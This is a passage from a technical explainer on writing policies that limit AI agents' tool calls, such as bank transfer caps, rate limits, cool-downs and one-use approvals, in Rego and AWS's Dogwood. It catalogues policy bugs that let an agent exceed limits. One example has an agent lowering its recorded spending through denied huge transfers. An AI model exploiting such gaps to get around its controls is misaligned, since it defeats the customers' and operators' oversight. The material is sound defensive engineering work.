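According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, a set contains only unique values, and policy authors should use an array when they need duplicates. The two past transfers of $2,000 therefore become a single 2000 in the set. OPA raises no error, because `sum` accepts both sets and arrays. Further transfers of $2,000 add nothing to the set either, so repeating them never triggers the limit. An agent stuck in a loop is likely to repeat the same amount, so the rule fails in one of the situations where it is most needed. A test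 with transfers of $1,500 and $2,000 would miss the mistake, because the rule totals different amounts correctly.

The same problem can occur one step earlier if `recent` collects whole events in a set. Two events merge if all their fields match, as they would for two transfers of the same amount to the same account in the same second. Collecting the events in an array or including a unique request identifier in each one avoids this.

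The mistake with a missing history happens because a comprehension's result is never undefined. In most of Rego, a reference to a missing field is undefined, and an undefined condition stops an `allow` rule from succeeding. But if `input.history` is missing, `recent("60m")` is an empty list, its sum is zero, and the rule treats the customer as having made no transfers.

A single bad event can disappear in the same way. By default, when a built-in function fails, OPA treats the result as undefined and continues. If one event has a timestamp that `time.parse_rfc3339_ns` can't parse, the comprehension leaves that event out and the total is too low. An event with no `amount` drops out too. The corrected policy checks the history before it uses it:

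```rego
history_ok if {
    is_array(input.history)
    time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.history_from) <= now - time.parse_duration_ns("60m")
    every e in input.history {
        is_number(e.amount)
        is_number(time.parse_rfc3339_ns(e.time))
    }
}

allow if {
    input.tool == "transfer_funds"
    input.args.amount > 0
    history_ok
    total_ok
}
```

The `is_array` line denies the transfer if the history is missing or is not a list, such as an error message from the store. A new customer's empty list still passes, because `every` is true for an empty list. The check on `history_from` covers incomplete histories. This extra field, which the enforcement point would have to supply, contains the start of the period that the list covers. If the program that queries the store fetches only the last 30 minutes, the rule denies the transfer instead of adding up half the window.

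With these checks, one corrupt event blocks all of the customer's transfers until the event leaves the list or someone repairs it. For money, that seems better than an undercount. The line that requires a positive amount prevents a smaller problem. The model writes `amount`, and a recorded transfer of minus $3,000 would lower the total and allow more spending.

The remaining mistake in the table is to test only what the agent has already spent:

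```rego
# Wrong: ignores the proposed transfer
total_ok if spent < 5000

# Right
total_ok if spent + input.args.amount <= 5000
```

With the wrong version, the agent can exceed the cap by the full size of its last transfer. At 10:40 the excess is $1,000, but a customer with no earlier transfers could send $1,000,000, because the rule only checks that the earlier total, zero, is less than 5,000. This mistake is easy to make when adapting a rate limit. `count(recent("5m")) < 3` correctly enforces a cap of three calls because each call adds exactly one, but the same pattern doesn't work for a total because a transfer can add any amount.

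The correction works only if the history excludes the current call. If the enforcement point records each request before it queries OPA, the history at 10:20 already contains the second transfer. The rule then counts it twice, gets $6,000 and denies a transfer that should pass. A log with separate request and response events for each transfer also causes double counting unless the rule selects one kind of event. The right kind depends on how the bank treats transfers that are still running or have failed, which also matters for simultaneous calls.

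A correctly written limit can also have no effect. A sample policy in Microsoft's tutorial has a `deny` rule for non-administrator agents that have used more than 8,192 tokens. By default, however, the toolkit queries OPA only for `allow`, and none of the sample's `allow` rules refers to `deny`, so an analyst's agent that has used 10,000 tokens can still run a web search. Adding `not deny` to each `allow` rule would make the limit take effect, but a call with no token count would still get through, because `deny` would be undefined. Requiring the count to be at most 8,192 inside `allow` avoids both problems.

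### What Rego leaves to the surrounding program

Rego has no construct for "within the last hour" or "since the last approval", so the policy writer has to write the timestamp comparison and choose which events to count. Other policy languages have temporal operators that do some of this.

The policy author also has to choose a clock. The policy above uses `input.now`, which the enforcement point supplies in the request, so the decision can be reproduced later. OPA's own clock function, `time.now_ns()`, returns the same value throughout one evaluation, so several windows in one policy all end at the same moment. But if an auditor reran the 10:40 decision the next morning, the function would return the new time, both transfers would be outside the window, and the result would change from deny to allow.

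Some ways of running OPA offer fewer functions. The AI SDK's package can run a policy inside the agent's own process after the developer compiles it to WebAssembly, a portable binary format. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Built-ins* lists `count` and `sum` as available in WebAssembly, but the time functions depend on the library that runs the compiled policy. A developer can avoid this dependence by sending all times as numbers, so that the rule only has to subtract. OPA's strict mode, which stops evaluation when a built-in function fails, isn't available in WebAssembly.

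Rego's larger gap is that it can't record the transfers it allows. *OWSM* (2025), by Baldo, Ion and colleagues, gives a limit of ten requests an hour as an example of a rule Rego can't enforce alone, because Rego can read a data store but not update it. If the services update the request count themselves, part of the policy ends up in their code.

Their solution is a program that wraps OPA. When a request arrives, the wrapper locks a data store, reads the current state and passes it to OPA along with the request. The policy has a rule with the reserved name `state`, whose output lists the values to change. The wrapper writes those values to the store, unlocks it and returns the rest of OPA's answer. In a sample policy for an API where each call costs one credit, this line updates the balance:

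```rego
state["counter"] := data.counter - 1 if allow
```

Reviewers can then read the limit and the update in one file, and OPA itself needs no changes. The sample is only a sketch, though, with one counter for one hard-coded user. Baldo and colleagues describe an allowance that resets every month, but the policy has no line that resets it.

The bank could write a token bucket in the same style. Here the request contains the stored level and the time of the last update:

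```rego
package bank.bucket

default allow := false

now := time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.now)
updated := time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.bucket.updated)
refill := (5000 * (now - updated)) / time.parse_duration_ns("1h")
level := min([5000, input.bucket.level + refill])

allow if {
    input.tool == "transfer_funds"
    input.args.amount > 0
    input.args.amount <= level
}

new_level := level - input.args.amount if allow
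```

At 10:20 the stored level is 3,000, the refill is about 1,667, and `new_level` is about 2,667. The calling program has to save `new_level` and the time. Otherwise, the check at 10:40 starts from the 10:00 level, leaves out the 10:20 transfer, and calculates a full bucket.

Another option is to take the counting out of the policy. In the setup agentgateway documents, the policy only picks out the attributes that identify a caller, such as a user ID. A separate rate-limit service keeps the counter, compares it with the limit and increments it if the call is within the limit. This suits the cap of three transfers in five minutes. The counter as described goes up by one for each request, so it wouldn't enforce a cap in dollars without some way to add each transfer's amount.

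Passing the log to Rego keeps more of the limit's definition in the policy than the other options do, so the bank can change the window or the cap without modifying a service. It also requires the most data for each decision.

### How the cost grows with the log

A sum has to read every event in the list, so the time for one check grows in proportion to the length of the history. If an agent makes 1,000 calls and each check reads all the earlier ones, the checks read 499,500 events in total.

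A rule that only needs to find one event can be faster. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* explains that OPA stops searching at the first match when a rule can have only one value. The cool-down above counts a list, so it always reads the whole history. It could stop at the first match if a separate rule looked for any transfer in the last minute and `allow` required that rule to fail.

Rules that compare events with one another can be much slower. Suppose the bank wants to stop all transfers once any account has received more than three payments in a day. A straightforward rule searches the whole list for each event to find others with the same recipient, which means a million comparisons for 1,000 events. OPA can avoid this by grouping the events by recipient in one pass, but only for comprehensions that meet certain conditions, such as appearing in an assignment and not in a negated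 expression.

The layout of the transfer log also affects evaluation speed if the bank loads the log into OPA's memory instead of sending it with each request. OPA converts stored data into an internal form during evaluation. It converts an object one key at a time, as a rule uses each key, but it converts an entire array as soon as a rule refers to it. If the log is one array for the whole bank, OPA converts every customer's transfers even when it checks a customer with only two. If the log is an object with one list per customer, OPA converts only the list it needs. OPA can also convert data in advance, when it arrives, but this uses more memory and slows down every update, and the log is updated with every transfer.

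Memory also limits long histories. The Open Policy Agent (OPA) project estimates that JSON data takes about 20 times as much space in OPA's memory as in a compact file, so 100,000 small records in an 8 MB file would take about 160 MB of memory. The transfer records in the running example are about the same size.

Published timings are for other kinds of policy. In a sample benchmark from Open Policy Agent, a small role-based policy with no history takes about 45 microseconds per evaluation. The same page gives 1 millisecond as a typical budget for authorising a call between services. Capital One's *Optimizing OPA performance* describes a policy that matched software vulnerabilities against a 46 MB array of risk scores. It made about 20.1 million row checks and took about 26 seconds. Storing the scores in an object keyed by vulnerability identifier cut the evaluation to 5 milliseconds.

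A spending limit wouldn't get the full benefit of that improvement, because a key can lead straight to one customer's transfers but the rule still has to add them up. The slow version is a better guide here. Its two slowest lines took about 24 seconds for the 20.1 million rows, or roughly 1.2 microseconds per row. At that speed, scanning 1,000 events would take just over a millisecond, and scanning 100,000 would take about 0.12 seconds. This is a rough estimate from one machine with profiling switched on. The bank's rule would be slower because it also parses a timestamp for every event.

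For one customer's transfers over an hour or a day, the delay from the scan is therefore unlikely to matter, especially since the model often needs a second or more to propose each call. The way the program calls OPA can add a longer delay. Microsoft says that starting OPA's command-line tool for each check adds 50 to 200 milliseconds, and recommends a running OPA server for production systems where speed matters.

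The scan becomes a problem when the log covers a whole organisation or the window lasts for weeks. The enforcement point can instead send only the events inside the longest window, or send subtotals for each minute for the rule to add up. Either change moves part of the limit out of the Rego file. If someone later extends the window from one hour to two in the policy but not in the query, the rule adds up one hour of transfers and treats the result as a two-hour total, unless it checks the period that the history covers.

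## Temporal operators inside the policy language

In Dogwood, the policy writer puts the time window in the rule, and the engine finds the matching events. Extending a limit from one hour to two means changing `1h` to `2h` in one place, with no separate query to update. AWS released the language in August 2026. According to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, the specification and a reference implementation are available under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so the bank could keep its rule about frozen accounts and add history-based conditions only where it needs them.

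A Dogwood rule begins like a Cedar rule, but conditions on past events go in a separate block that starts with `when temporal` or `unless temporal`. This example, adapted from AWS, uses the simplest operator, `formerly`:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds",
    resource
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 3m AgentCore::Action::"Bank___get_account_balance"::error {
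        eventResource: resource
    }
};
```

The rule blocks transfers for three minutes after the engine denies a balance lookup. It doesn't distinguish a denial from a tool failure, so a short outage of the balance service would block transfers too.

### From the history to Cedar's decision

Dogwood works out the temporal condition before Cedar runs. Suppose the agent proposes a transfer at 10:00, after its successful balance lookup at 9:58. The decision takes these steps:

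1. The gateway sends the request to the policy engine, which retrieves the session's earlier events.
2. The engine treats the current request as the newest event in that history.
3. It searches the last three minutes for an error event from `get_account_balance`. It finds only a request and a response, so the condition is false.
4. It writes `false` into an extra field in the request's context.
5. Cedar evaluates all the policies, with that field as one of its inputs. The `forbid` rule doesn't match, so the transfer goes through if some `permit` rule matches.

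By the last step, the rule has become ordinary Cedar. With an invented name for the extra field, it would look like this:

```cedar
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds",
    resource
)
when { context.recent_lookup_error };
```

An enforcement point that calculates a customer's total and sends it to OPA divides the work in much the same way. Dogwood's advantage is that the definition of the total stays in the policy file, where a reviewer can read it. The same policy can also contain ordinary Cedar conditions and calls to AWS's content filters, and it applies only if all its conditions hold.

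### Metric first-order temporal logic

According to InfoQ, Dogwood's operators are macros, shorthand for longer formulas in a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" means that a formula can refer to moments other than the present, and "metric" means that it can measure the time between them. "First-order" means that it can contain variables, so a rule can require the account in a transfer to match the one an earlier lookup returned.

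The logic treats a history as a numbered sequence of time points. Time point $i$ has a timestamp $\tau_i$ and contains whatever happened then. Dogwood's `formerly` corresponds to the operator "once within". If $\varphi$ is a condition and $w$ the length of the window, then

$$
\text{once}_w\,\varphi \text{ holds at } i \iff \text{there is a } j \le i \text{ with } \tau_i - \tau_j \le w \text{ and } \varphi \text{ holds at } j
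$$

The operator "since within" takes two conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\varphi \;\text{since}_w\; \psi \text{ holds at } i \iff {} & \text{there is a } j \le i \text{ with } \tau_i - \tau_j \le w \text{ such that } \psi \text{ holds at } j \\
& \text{and } \varphi \text{ holds at every } k \text{ with } j < k \le i
\end{aligned}
$$

In words, $\psi$ happened recently enough, and $\varphi$ has been true at every time point after it. If $\psi$ is "the customer approved" and $\varphi$ is "no transfer completed", the formula describes an approval that the agent hasn't used yet. Both definitions allow $j = i$, so the past includes the present, which causes one of the mistakes described below.

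The logic comes from research on runtime monitoring, in which a program checks another system's behaviour against formal rules while that system runs. In *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić study which rules a monitor can enforce if it can both suppress and cause actions. AgentCore can only suppress them, so it can block a transfer but can't send the customer a receipt that a rule requires.

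Dogwood's four main operators apply to past events. The language's roadmap includes rules that require a later event, such as a receipt within an hour of each transfer, and windows with fixed clock boundaries. For now, Dogwood's windows always slide, which suits the bank's 60-minute limit but not an allowance that resets at midnight.

### Counting transfers

The bank's cap of three transfers in five minutes needs the `count` operator:

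```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds",
    resource
)
when temporal {
    exists (n: Long).
        (count for (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 5m (
                AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds"::request {
                    eventResource: resource
                } && tp(t)
            ))) == n
        && n > 3
};
```

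The innermost part of the condition matches a transfer request, and `tp(t)` stores the number of its time point in the variable `t`. `formerly within 5m` finds all such requests in the last five minutes, and `count` counts the values of `t`. `exists (n: Long)` and `== n` only name the result, so that the last line can compare it with 3.

The Rego version of this rule added one to the count for the proposed transfer. Here the history already includes the current request, so the fourth transfer within five minutes makes `n` equal to 4 and the rule blocks it. Adding one here too would make the rule block the third transfer.

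InfoQ lists shorter names for these operations, including `count_within` and `sum_within`. AWS's examples for AgentCore use the long form.

### Adding up the running example

The limit on the total has the same structure, with an extra variable for the amount:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds",
    resource
)
when temporal {
    exists (total: Long).
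        (sum amt for (amt: Long), (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 1h (
                AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds"::request {
                    eventResource: resource,
                    input.amount: amt
                } && tp(t)
            ))) == total
        && total > 5000
};
```

The line `input.amount: amt` copies each request's amount into `amt`. The rule doesn't mention the customer, because AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session and caller. It therefore caps only each session's total, which doesn't fully enforce the bank's limit per customer.

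At 10:00 the sum is $2,000 and at 10:20 it is $4,000, so the rule blocks neither transfer. If the events in the session are numbered from the balance lookup at 9:58, the search at 10:40 finds these requests:

| Request | `amt` | `t` |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 2000 | 3 |
| 10:20 | 2000 | 5 |
| 10:40, the current one | 2000 | 7 |

The total is $6,000, so the rule applies and Cedar denies the transfer.

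The variable `t` keeps requests for equal amounts separate, even though the rule never uses its value. A formula in this kind of logic produces a set of variable assignments, so identical ones merge, as they do inside curly braces in Rego. With `t`, the three requests give three different pairs, (2000, 3), (2000, 5) and (2000, 7). Without it, they all give the assignment `amt = 2000`, so the sum is $2,000 and the transfer passes. `tp(t)` must be inside `formerly` to record when each past request happened. Outside, it would give the current time point for all of them, and the equal amounts would merge again.

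The final comparison also determines whether a total exactly equal to the limit is allowed. AWS's budget example blocks a transfer when `total >= 3000`, so the third of three $1,000 transfers fails even though the total would be exactly $3,000. A policy that enforces "at most $5,000" must block only when `total > 5000`. As in Rego, the bank should also reject amounts of zero or less, which it can do in Cedar with an ordinary condition.

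Whether the 11:05 transfer passes depends on whether AgentCore counts the denied 10:40 attempt. Under AWS's event schema, that attempt left only an error event, so it isn't counted, the total is $4,000, and the transfer passes. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says instead that `::request` covers every attempt, including denied ones. The total would then be $6,000, and the customer would have to wait longer. The bank can find out which is right by replaying these four transfers on a test gateway.

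### Counting different accounts

A cap on distinct targets uses the merging of equal values deliberately. Leaving out the time point and keeping the account number gives one assignment per account, however many transfers went to it. In the same style as the other rules, the bank's cap of four accounts a day would be:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds",
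    resource
)
when temporal {
    exists (n: Long).
        (count for (account: String).
            where (formerly within 24h (
                AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds"::request {
                    eventResource: resource,
                    input.toAccount: account
                }
            ))) == n
        && n > 4
};
```

This version follows from the logic, but the bank should test it before relying on it. Dogwood has an operator for counting distinct values, `count_distinct_within`, whereas AWS lists only `count` and `sum` as aggregations in AgentCore. AWS also warns that `count` counts events and can't establish that they came from different callers, so a rule that requires two approvals could accept two from the same person.

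### When a request matches itself

Suppose the bank writes its one-minute cool-down as a search for an earlier transfer request:

```
// Wrong: the current request matches
formerly within 1m AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds"::request {
    eventResource: resource
}
```

In a `forbid` rule, this blocks every transfer, including the customer's first. The engine adds the current request to the history before it runs the search, so the search always finds a transfer request that is zero seconds old, however long the customer waits between attempts.

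Searching for `::response` instead fixes the problem, because the current call hasn't produced a response yet. The 10:00 transfer passes and completes at 10:00:01. Another attempt at 10:00:30 fails because that response is within the window. By 10:01:30, the response is outside the window.

The response version misses a transfer that has started but not finished, which matters when an agent makes several calls at once. The bank could instead count transfer requests in the last minute, including the current one, and block the call if there is more than one. The minute then runs from the start of the previous transfer rather than its completion.

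A self-match is more dangerous in a `permit` rule. Imagine a rule meant to allow transfers only to accounts that have already received one today:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds",
    resource
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds"::request {
        eventResource: resource,
        input.toAccount: context.input.toAccount
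    }
};
```

The current request is itself a transfer to the account in question, so it satisfies the rule's requirement and any account passes. The rule would appear to work until somebody tried an account that it should refuse, whereas the broken cool-down would block every transfer and draw complaints on its first day.

### Approvals that cover one transfer

Suppose the bank enforces its confirmation rule for transfers above $1,000 by adding a tool, `approve_transfer`, that sends the details to the customer's phone and returns the customer's answer. At 9:59 the customer approves a $2,000 transfer to account A-77.

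A rule that uses `formerly` to look for an approval within the last hour would accept that approval at 10:00, and again at 10:20 and 10:40. The approval stays in the history after the agent has used it, and `formerly` only checks that it is there. To make each approval work once, the rule has to check what has happened after it:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds",
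    resource
)
when { context.input.amount > 1000 }
unless temporal {
    !AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds"::response {
        eventResource: resource,
        input.toAccount: context.input.toAccount,
        input.amount: context.input.amount
    }
    since within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Bank___approve_transfer"::response {
        eventResource: resource,
        input.toAccount: context.input.toAccount,
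        input.amount: context.input.amount,
        output.approved: true
    }
};
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The exception applies if the customer approved this account and amount within the last hour and no such transfer has completed since. Considering only the approval, the two operators give these decisions:

| Transfer of $2,000 to A-77 | With `formerly` | With `since` |
|---|---|---|
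| 10:00 | allow | allow |
| 10:20 | allow | deny |
| 10:40 | allow | deny |

AWS's version of this pattern has no account or amount in the negated part, so any completed transfer uses up the approval. In the bank's case, an unrelated $50 transfer at 9:59:30 would force the customer to approve the $2,000 again. Repeating the account and amount in the negated part avoids this.

Approvals don't accumulate. If the customer approves the same transfer twice before the agent makes it, the first completed transfer uses up both approvals. This errs on the safe side, though it may confuse a customer who wanted to pay twice. A failed transfer produces no response event, so its approval remains valid for another try. NOMOS is stricter and requires a new confirmation after a failure.

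The negated part has to use `::response` for the same reason as the cool-down. With `::request`, the current transfer would count as a transfer since the approval, so the rule would reject every transfer. With `::response`, however, two transfers in progress at the same time can share an approval.

### How permits can cancel a requirement

One matching `permit` is enough when no `forbid` applies, so a policy author can easily disable a history-dependent requirement by accident. In AWS's guide, the lookup requirement is a `permit` that matches only after a lookup, while the limits on rates and totals come with an instruction to add a plain `permit` for `transfer_funds`. If a bank copies both examples, the plain `permit` matches every transfer, and the agent no longer needs a lookup.

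Writing the requirement as a `forbid` with an exception avoids this:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds",
    resource
)
unless temporal {
    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Bank___get_account_balance"::response {
        eventResource: resource,
        output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
    }
};
```

The bank then needs one plain `permit` for transfers, and each `forbid` applies whatever other rules say.

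AWS staff made this mistake in a walkthrough for a private bank, which HKU SPACE AI Hub republished. Five of the walkthrough's policies are `permit` rules for `execute_trade`, including one that checks for a recent price quote and one that sets a session budget of $60,000. If the bank installed them together, a trade with a recent quote would pass even after the budget had run out. The budget rule also mistakenly adds up a field of the price-lookup tool instead of the value of the trades.

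Another policy in the walkthrough is meant to remove the agent's permission to trade after 15 minutes without contact from the human adviser, but it does the opposite. It has the form `permit ... unless temporal`, with recent contact as the exception, so it permits trades when the adviser is away and gives no permission when the adviser is present. Replacing `unless` with `when` would correct it.

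These errors are in sample code, and the language behaves as defined. But specialists at the company that built Dogwood published them, which suggests that other policy authors will make similar ones. In Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who co-authored the release, concedes that Dogwood policies can look hard to read and write, but says the best coding agents already write them well. AWS supplies instructions for agents that write these policies. Someone still has to notice an `unless` that should be a `when`, and Cedar's automated analysis doesn't cover temporal conditions.

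### Quotas and running costs

In August 2026, AWS's documentation set these limits for AgentCore:

| Quota | Value |
|---|---|
| Temporal policies per policy engine | 25 |
| Temporal operators per policy | 3 |
| Longest window | 24 hours |

A bank that wanted a rate limit, a total and a cool-down for each of ten tools would need 30 policies if it wrote each limit separately. The limit on operators restricts long procedures more than it restricts simple caps. AWS handles a required sequence with one policy per step, each checking for the previous step. The quotas may change, and AWS's material is inconsistent about them. The private-bank walkthrough says the standard price includes the first 100 temporal policies per engine, four times as many as the documentation allows.

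Outside AgentCore, policies can run on the reference interpreter or the Dogwood Local Engine. InfoQ reports that AWS intends the interpreter for exploring and testing the language and advises against using it for authorisation in production. The Local Engine, which AWS released later, runs policies on the user's own machine. Strands Box, an AWS sandbox for coding agents that was in developer preview in October 2026, uses the Local Engine to check shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic against one shared history. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to Slack three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can tell that it has to wait. If the user gives the agent direct access to files, reads of those files bypass the engine and are not recorded in the history, so rules cannot take them into account.

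Temporal conditions also take longer to evaluate than plain Cedar, and the time can grow with the length of the event log. How much it must grow depends on the operator. For the `formerly` rule about failed lookups, an engine could keep only the time of the latest failure. A sum over a sliding window needs more than one stored value, as with the bank's own running totals. According to the private-bank walkthrough, AgentCore retrieves only the actions, inputs and outputs relevant to the policies, and deletes events after 24 hours. An agent making one successful call per second for a day would still leave 172,800 request and response events.

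AgentCore also processes only one authorisation request at a time in each session, so a slow check can hold up the session's other calls. For this reason, AWS recommends keeping sessions narrow. The bank can measure the delay with AgentCore's `TemporalLatency` metric, which records how many milliseconds each temporal evaluation takes. The documentation gives no typical figures, so it would be useful to test the sum policy in a nearly empty session and again in one with a full day of events.

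## Counting calls that run together, fail or are retried

Dogwood's sum rule counts transfer requests, although money moves only when a transfer completes. This makes no difference in the running example, because each transfer finishes a second after it starts. But agents often make several tool calls at once, and tools sometimes fail or never return a result. Requests and completed transfers then add up to different totals, and the bank has to decide which total the limit applies to.

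### The gap between the check and the update

To enforce a cumulative limit, software has to read the total, check it and then record the new transfer. A second call that arrives before the record is complete gets checked against an old total. Suppose the bank keeps its history in a database and sends it to OPA with each request. Two transfers of $3,000 arrive a few milliseconds apart:

| Step | First transfer | Second transfer |
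|---|---|---|
| 1 | The enforcement point reads a total of $0 | |
| 2 | | The enforcement point reads a total of $0 |
| 3 | OPA allows $3,000 | |
| 4 | | OPA allows $3,000 |
| 5 | The database records $3,000 | |
| 6 | | The database records another $3,000 |

Both decisions are correct for the history that OPA received, yet $6,000 leaves the account under a $5,000 cap.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It also affects files, where an attacker can redirect a path after a program checks it and before the program opens it. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes a runtime that reduces this risk by replacing paths, where it can, with file descriptors, which refer to files already open. For a spending limit, the check and the update have to be atomic, meaning no other check can happen between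 them.

In an AWS example reported by InfoQ, three $2,000 transfers arrive together under a $5,000 cap, and none has completed when the engine checks the third.

| Transfer | Sum of responses | Decision | Sum of requests, this one included | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

The two rules differ only in whether they use `::response` or `::request`. The response version also doesn't count the proposed transfer, but all three transfers would still pass if it did, because each check would compare $2,000 with $5,000.

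Counting requests isn't enough by itself to enforce a limit. AgentCore allows only one authorisation request at a time in each session, so the first two requests are in the history before it checks the third. An engine that checked all three at once might count only the current request in each check and allow all three. Anyone copying the rule to another engine therefore needs to know how that engine handles simultaneous requests.

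### What a count of requests gets wrong

When the engine allows a transfer but the payment system rejects it, the transfer leaves both a request event and an error event. If the payment system is down and the agent tries a $2,000 transfer twice, the requests add up to $4,000 although no money has moved. The engine then denies a third attempt under the limit, even if the payment system has recovered. AWS gives a similar rule that allows at most three refund attempts per account in an hour, and confirms that failed refunds count. A customer whose refund fails three times would have to wait.

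Subtracting the error events from the total is safe only if the history distinguishes failed transfers from denied ones, because AgentCore also records an error when a policy denies a call. If a denied call leaves no request event, its amount would be subtracted without ever having been added. An agent could then propose a $1,000,000 transfer, be denied, and lower its recorded spending by that amount, which could make the limit useless.

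Whether denied calls do leave a request event matters for ordinary use too. Suppose the customer has already spent $4,000 in the last hour. The agent proposes $2,000, which the engine denies, and then tries $500:

| Proposed transfer | Total if denied attempts don't count | Total if they count |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $6,000, deny | $6,000, deny |
| $500 | $4,500, allow | $6,500, deny |

The event schema in AWS's authoring guide conflicts with AWS's post on writing policies from natural language on this point, as it does on the 11:05 transfer in the running example. The schema has a request event "for each authorized request".

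The current documentation supports the schema. AWS states that an event's kind reflects the outcome, that a denied action becomes an error event, and that a condition matches only the kind it names. But the documentation doesn't explicitly rule out a request event for the same denied call. The word "authorized" is also ambiguous, since the authoring guide elsewhere describes the current action as "being authorized" before any decision.

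Another example in the guide supports the same reading. Two `forbid` rules make transfers and transaction-history lookups mutually exclusive, so a request for either blocks the other for two minutes. If denied requests counted, a transfer followed by a denied lookup would block both tools, and further attempts at either could keep both blocked indefinitely. That is hard to reconcile with the guide's description, in which whichever action runs first blocks the other.

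Denied attempts therefore probably don't count in AgentCore, though the bank should still confirm this on a test gateway.

AWS's post calls counting every attempt the safer choice for a cap. That seems wrong for denied calls under a spending limit, because they move no money. Counting them would also let one mistaken proposal of $200,000 block all transfers for an hour. Counting every attempt makes more sense for identity checks, where repeated failures may mean someone is guessing.

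Request counting can also allow too much if a tool is slow. Say the agent requests a $3,000 transfer at 10:00, but the payment system doesn't complete it until 10:50. At 11:01 the request is outside the one-hour window, so the rule allows another $5,000. If that transfer completes immediately, $8,000 has left the account in eleven minutes.

### Reserving money before the call

A reservation avoids these problems by setting aside part of the budget while a transfer is running. The enforcement point and its database handle each transfer as follows:

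1. Lock the customer's record so that no other check can use it.
2. Add up the completed transfers in the window and all open reservations.
3. Ask the policy engine whether the proposed amount fits. If it doesn't, unlock the record and deny the call.
4. If it fits, save a reservation with the amount, a unique identifier and a deadline, then unlock the record.
5. Run the transfer and pass the identifier to the payment system.
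6. If the transfer succeeds, confirm the reservation and record the completion time. If it definitely fails, release the reservation.
7. If the deadline passes without an answer, keep the reservation and ask the payment system what happened.

The wrapper that Baldo and colleagues built around OPA could handle the first four steps, but the surrounding program would still have to confirm or release each reservation.

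The bank's Rego policy needs a new definition of `spent`:

```rego
counts(e) if e.state == "reserved"

counts(e) if {
    e.state == "confirmed"
    time.parse_rfc3339_ns(e.time) > now - time.parse_duration_ns("60m")
}

spent := sum([e.amount |
    some e in input.history
    e.tool == "transfer_funds"
    counts(e)
])
```

An open reservation counts however old it is, and a confirmed transfer counts for 60 minutes after completion. The enforcement point must therefore send every open reservation, not just those from the last hour. The policy should also reject a history containing an event with an unfamiliar `state`, because the sum would otherwise silently omit that event.

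Here is how the accounts would look for three transfers that start almost together. The first succeeds, the second fails and the answer to the third gets lost:

| Time | What happens | Confirmed | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Transfer A reserves $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| 10:00:00 | Transfer B reserves $1,500 | $0 | $3,500 | $1,500 |
| 10:00:01 | Transfer C reserves $1,000 | $0 | $4,500 | $500 |
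| 10:00:02 | A succeeds | $2,000 | $2,500 | $500 |
| 10:00:03 | B fails because the destination account is closed | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 10:00:31 | C reaches its deadline without an answer | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 10:02:00 | The payment system reports that C succeeded | $3,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

If the bank had released C's $1,000 at the deadline, the agent could have transferred another $3,000, bringing the real total to $6,000. If the payment system has no record of C, the request may still be in a queue, and the bank should cancel it there before releasing the money. If the bank can't find out whether C went through, the cautious choice is to treat it as completed.

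The deadline has to suit the tool. AWS mentions builds that run for twenty minutes and approvals that arrive the next morning. A thirty-second deadline would cause many unnecessary queries about calls like these.

Reservations can cause refusals that turn out to be unnecessary. At 10:00:01 the agent couldn't have transferred another $1,000, but B failed two seconds later, which left room for it. The refusal should therefore indicate whether reservations or completed transfers used up the budget, because a short wait might help if it was reservations.

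Dogwood's request events behave somewhat like reservations that nobody can release. The amount counts toward the total from the request until the window ends, whatever happens to the transfer. For a bank with few failures and fast payments, that may be accurate enough to avoid building a reservation system.

### Retries and duplicate payments

When transfer C gets no answer, the agent will probably try again. If the first attempt succeeded, the customer pays twice. A $5,000 limit on the total doesn't prevent this, because $2,000 in duplicate payments is well below it.

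The usual protection is an idempotency key, a string that is unique to each operation and stays the same when software retries it. The payment system stores the key with the result. If it receives the same key again, it returns the stored result without making another payment. The enforcement point can use the key as the reservation's identifier, so that a retry finds the existing $1,000 reservation instead of creating a second one. Both systems should refuse a retry that has the same key but a different amount or recipient.

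Deciding which calls should share a key is harder. If a network connection drops, the gateway can resend the same tool call with the same key, but if the model reads a time-out message and proposes the transfer again, the gateway receives a new tool call. Comparing the arguments won't show whether this is a retry, because a customer can want two identical transfers, as in the running example. So the key should come from the task, for instance an invoice number or the identifier of the customer's approval, and the model shouldn't be able to change it.

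Dogwood's one-use approval rule can also fail when a response is lost. The rule treats an approval as unused until a transfer response appears in the history. If the payment succeeds but AgentCore records no response, a second transfer can use the same approval. An idempotency key tied to the approval would stop the duplicate at the payment system.

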